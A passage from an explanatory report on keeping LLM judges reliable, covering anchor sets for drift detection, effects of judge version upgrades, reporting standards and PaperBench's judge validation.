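| New judge version | The existing labelled items, before the new version grades anything that matters |
| Edited rubric or judge prompt | The existing items, with new labels if the edit changes what counts as correct |
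| Longer inputs | A new slice of long items and a count of failed calls |

Of these events, a new graded model requires the most work to retest, because the old labels don't cover its mistakes. A new judge version requires the least, as long as the company has kept its labelled items.

A provider may update a model without announcing it or changing its name, and customers may gradually start pasting in longer documents. Detecting a model update requires an anchor set, which is a fixed set of labelled items that the judge re-grades at intervals. Changes in what customers submit can be detected only if input lengths and topics are recorded.

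### Building and running an anchor set

An anchor set should contain a random sample of real outputs, with enough incorrect ones to measure specificity. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also recommends including items near the boundary between two labels, where a change in the model is most likely to show. These borderline items exaggerate how often verdicts change, so the team should report results for the random sample separately. Two people should label each item and settle their disagreements. If the team later adds or replaces items, it should give the set a new version number and not compare results across versions.

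According to the same paper, 30 to 50 items are enough to detect a change of 0.05 in kappa on simple labels. That seems far too few, because if half of the items are truly correct and half incorrect, such a change corresponds to 2.5 points of accuracy, or about one item in a set of 50. A set that small can show that a judge is broken, but it can't reliably show that a judge has become slightly stricter.

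The experiments in *Who Drifted* give a better idea of how large the anchor set needs to be. They used simulated streams of 1,200 items from two datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. After item 300, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised most average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one re-graded for every five live items, the monitor detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-graded for every 20 live items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Even with the larger set, the monitor needed a median of about 500 live items to detect the change.

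Checking the anchors after every new verdict creates a statistical problem, because a test with a 5% error rate will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs often enough. A rolling test of this kind did so in 75% of the chatbot streams in which nothing had changed. *Who Drifted* replaces it with a betting scheme:

1. The monitor starts with one unit of play money for each criterion and each direction of change.
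2. With every re-graded anchor, it bets part of the money that the gap between the judge and the human label has moved in that direction.
3. If the judge hasn't changed, the money doesn't grow on average, so the chance that one bet ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%.
4. With five criteria and two directions there are ten bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often anyone looks.

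### Telling a changed judge from changed outputs

New outputs can't affect the anchor scores, so comparing these with the live scores narrows down the cause of a change.

| Anchor scores | Live scores | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Fall | The outputs or questions have changed |
| Move | Steady | The judge has changed, and a change in the outputs may be hiding it |
| Move | Fall | The judge has changed, and the outputs may have changed too |

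A stricter judge also lowers the live scores, which may set off the alarm on those scores before the anchor check detects the change. The monitor in *Who Drifted* therefore waits for a set number of further items before attributing the change to the graded system. In tests on chatbot answers with a stricter judge prompt, a wait of 50 items led to 29 wrong attributions in 120 runs, and a wait of 300 items led to 10. Slow anchor checks can also cause wrong attributions. In another test, with 50 anchors and a check every 20 items, the monitor attributed the change to the graded system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

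Re-grading stored outputs can show how much of a change in results comes from the judge. Suppose the old judge accepted 84% of last month's replies and the new judge accepts 78% of this month's. If the new judge accepts 79% of last month's replies, five of the six points come from the judge and one from the replies. If the old judge is still available, the company can also have it grade this month's replies to check whether the difference between the judges is the same on both sets.

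An anchor set is seriously limited because a judge that never changes will always pass the anchor test, even if a new chatbot makes mistakes the judge can't detect.

### When a new judge replaces an old one

Many teams expect a newer judge to be better, or at least stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested three pairs of old and new open models on machine-learning research proposals. The table shows results for proposals outside the paper's anchor set, with shifts in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

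| Change of judge | Average shift | Turnover in the top 30% | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (compatible with no change) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Some turnover occurs even when the same version of a judge is run twice. Changing the version added 12 points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

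The average shift revealed little about what had gone wrong. The new Gemma was 0.80 SD stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on strong ones, so no constant correction could restore the old scores. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, but its written explanations remained specific to each proposal, so reading a few of them would not have exposed the problem. On code reviews, the new Mistral still distinguished good work from bad. The failure was therefore an interaction between the new version and the type of task, since neither explains it alone.

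Zhang and Yang recommend a check of about 200 judge calls on anchors, with three questions in a fixed order:

1. Has the judge stopped distinguishing between items? If more than half of the scores are identical, or good and flawed items score almost the same, don't use it.
2. Has the order changed more than it does when the same version runs twice? If so, re-grade everything with the new judge or keep the old one.
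3. Has only the level of the scores moved? If more than 10% of items cross the acceptance threshold, adjust the new scores using the anchors.

They tried these rules on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, using 48 anchors. Of these, 12.5% had crossed the threshold, and the rules called for an adjustment. On the larger set of proposals, 33% had crossed it, and the adjustment reduced this to 19%. The anchors had revealed the right type of problem but greatly understated its size. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift, at 0.30 SD compared with 0.11 SD on the other proposals. Many of the anchors were deliberately clean or flawed examples, so a random sample of real outputs might have predicted both results better.

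Upgrades don't reliably make a judge more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7 as two upgrade paths, along with two judges from other families.

| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
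| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, both for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one on LLMBar and one on Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before it, and the differences were at most 2.2 points. The tests could have missed gains that small, so the releases may not be equally good, but a team can't assume that a newer one will do better on its own task. Even MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

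Repeated votes were no substitute for a better judge. For Qwen3 judges on LLMBar, the errors of repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes were equivalent to little more than one. The accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because majority voting should make a judge worse if it is right less than half of the time. The predictions for all the juries of repeated votes are better evidence. A formula that assumed independent errors was off by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, while one that used the measured correlation was off by less than one point on both.

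### What a report on a judge should state

- The judge's exact version, prompt, rubric and settings, and how the software handles ties, failed calls and verdicts it can't read.
- The decision that depends on the scores, and the pass mark that the team set in advance.
- The source of the reference labels, and how often the people who supplied them agreed.
- The graded models, the types and lengths of output, and the numbers of correct and incorrect items.
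- Sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, for each graded model and each condition, including the likely combination.
- How often verdicts change on a second run and, for pairwise judges, when the answers swap places. For a panel, the correlation between its members' errors.
- Any correction to the scores, and the labels used for it.
- The date of the last test, the anchor results since then, and the events that will trigger another test.

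The way an experiment handles unreadable verdicts can undermine its results. When Yang and colleagues had judges debate, accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. Their software counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A and didn't record how many there were, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

Laboratories' reports show why the judge's version belongs on the list. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card compares a new model with an older one, deep research, on questions in several languages. OpenAI had made the grader stricter in between but left the older scores unadjusted, although it estimated that they would be around 3% lower under the new grader. The table therefore makes the new model look worse relative to deep research than it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that policies,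 graders and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare its safety scores with those in earlier cards. When OpenAI updated some of the alignment evaluations after publication, it added Astra's results on the new versions, which helps readers see the effect of the changes.

*PaperBench* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, describes its judge in much more detail. It gives the exact o3-mini version and reasoning setting and explains which files the judge reads for each type of requirement. To validate the judge, the researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand, requirement by requirement. The judge scored 0.83 on accuracy, precision, recall and F1. The larger o1 reached 0.84, but grading cost $830 per paper instead of $66.

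Judged by the list, the description of the judge is strong, but the evidence about its errors is more limited. The requirements come from only five papers, and a judge that misunderstands one paper can get many of that paper's requirements wrong. Some attempts were versions of the original authors' code, whose mistakes may differ from those in code written by an AI agent. The four headline figures also don't directly show the judge's specificity, which matters most when agents fail most of the requirements.

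The benchmark's results suggest that the judge behaved differently on the agents' work. The weakest agent scored 2.6%. If the judge had accepted 17% of unmet requirements, that agent would probably have scored considerably higher, even though an attempt without a script to reproduce its results automatically gets zero on two of the three types of requirement. The judge's specificity on such weak attempts was probably well above 83%, perhaps because so much was plainly missing. A stronger agent that leaves smaller gaps in nearly complete code would make the judge's task harder, and the team would need to label that agent's attempts to measure how much.
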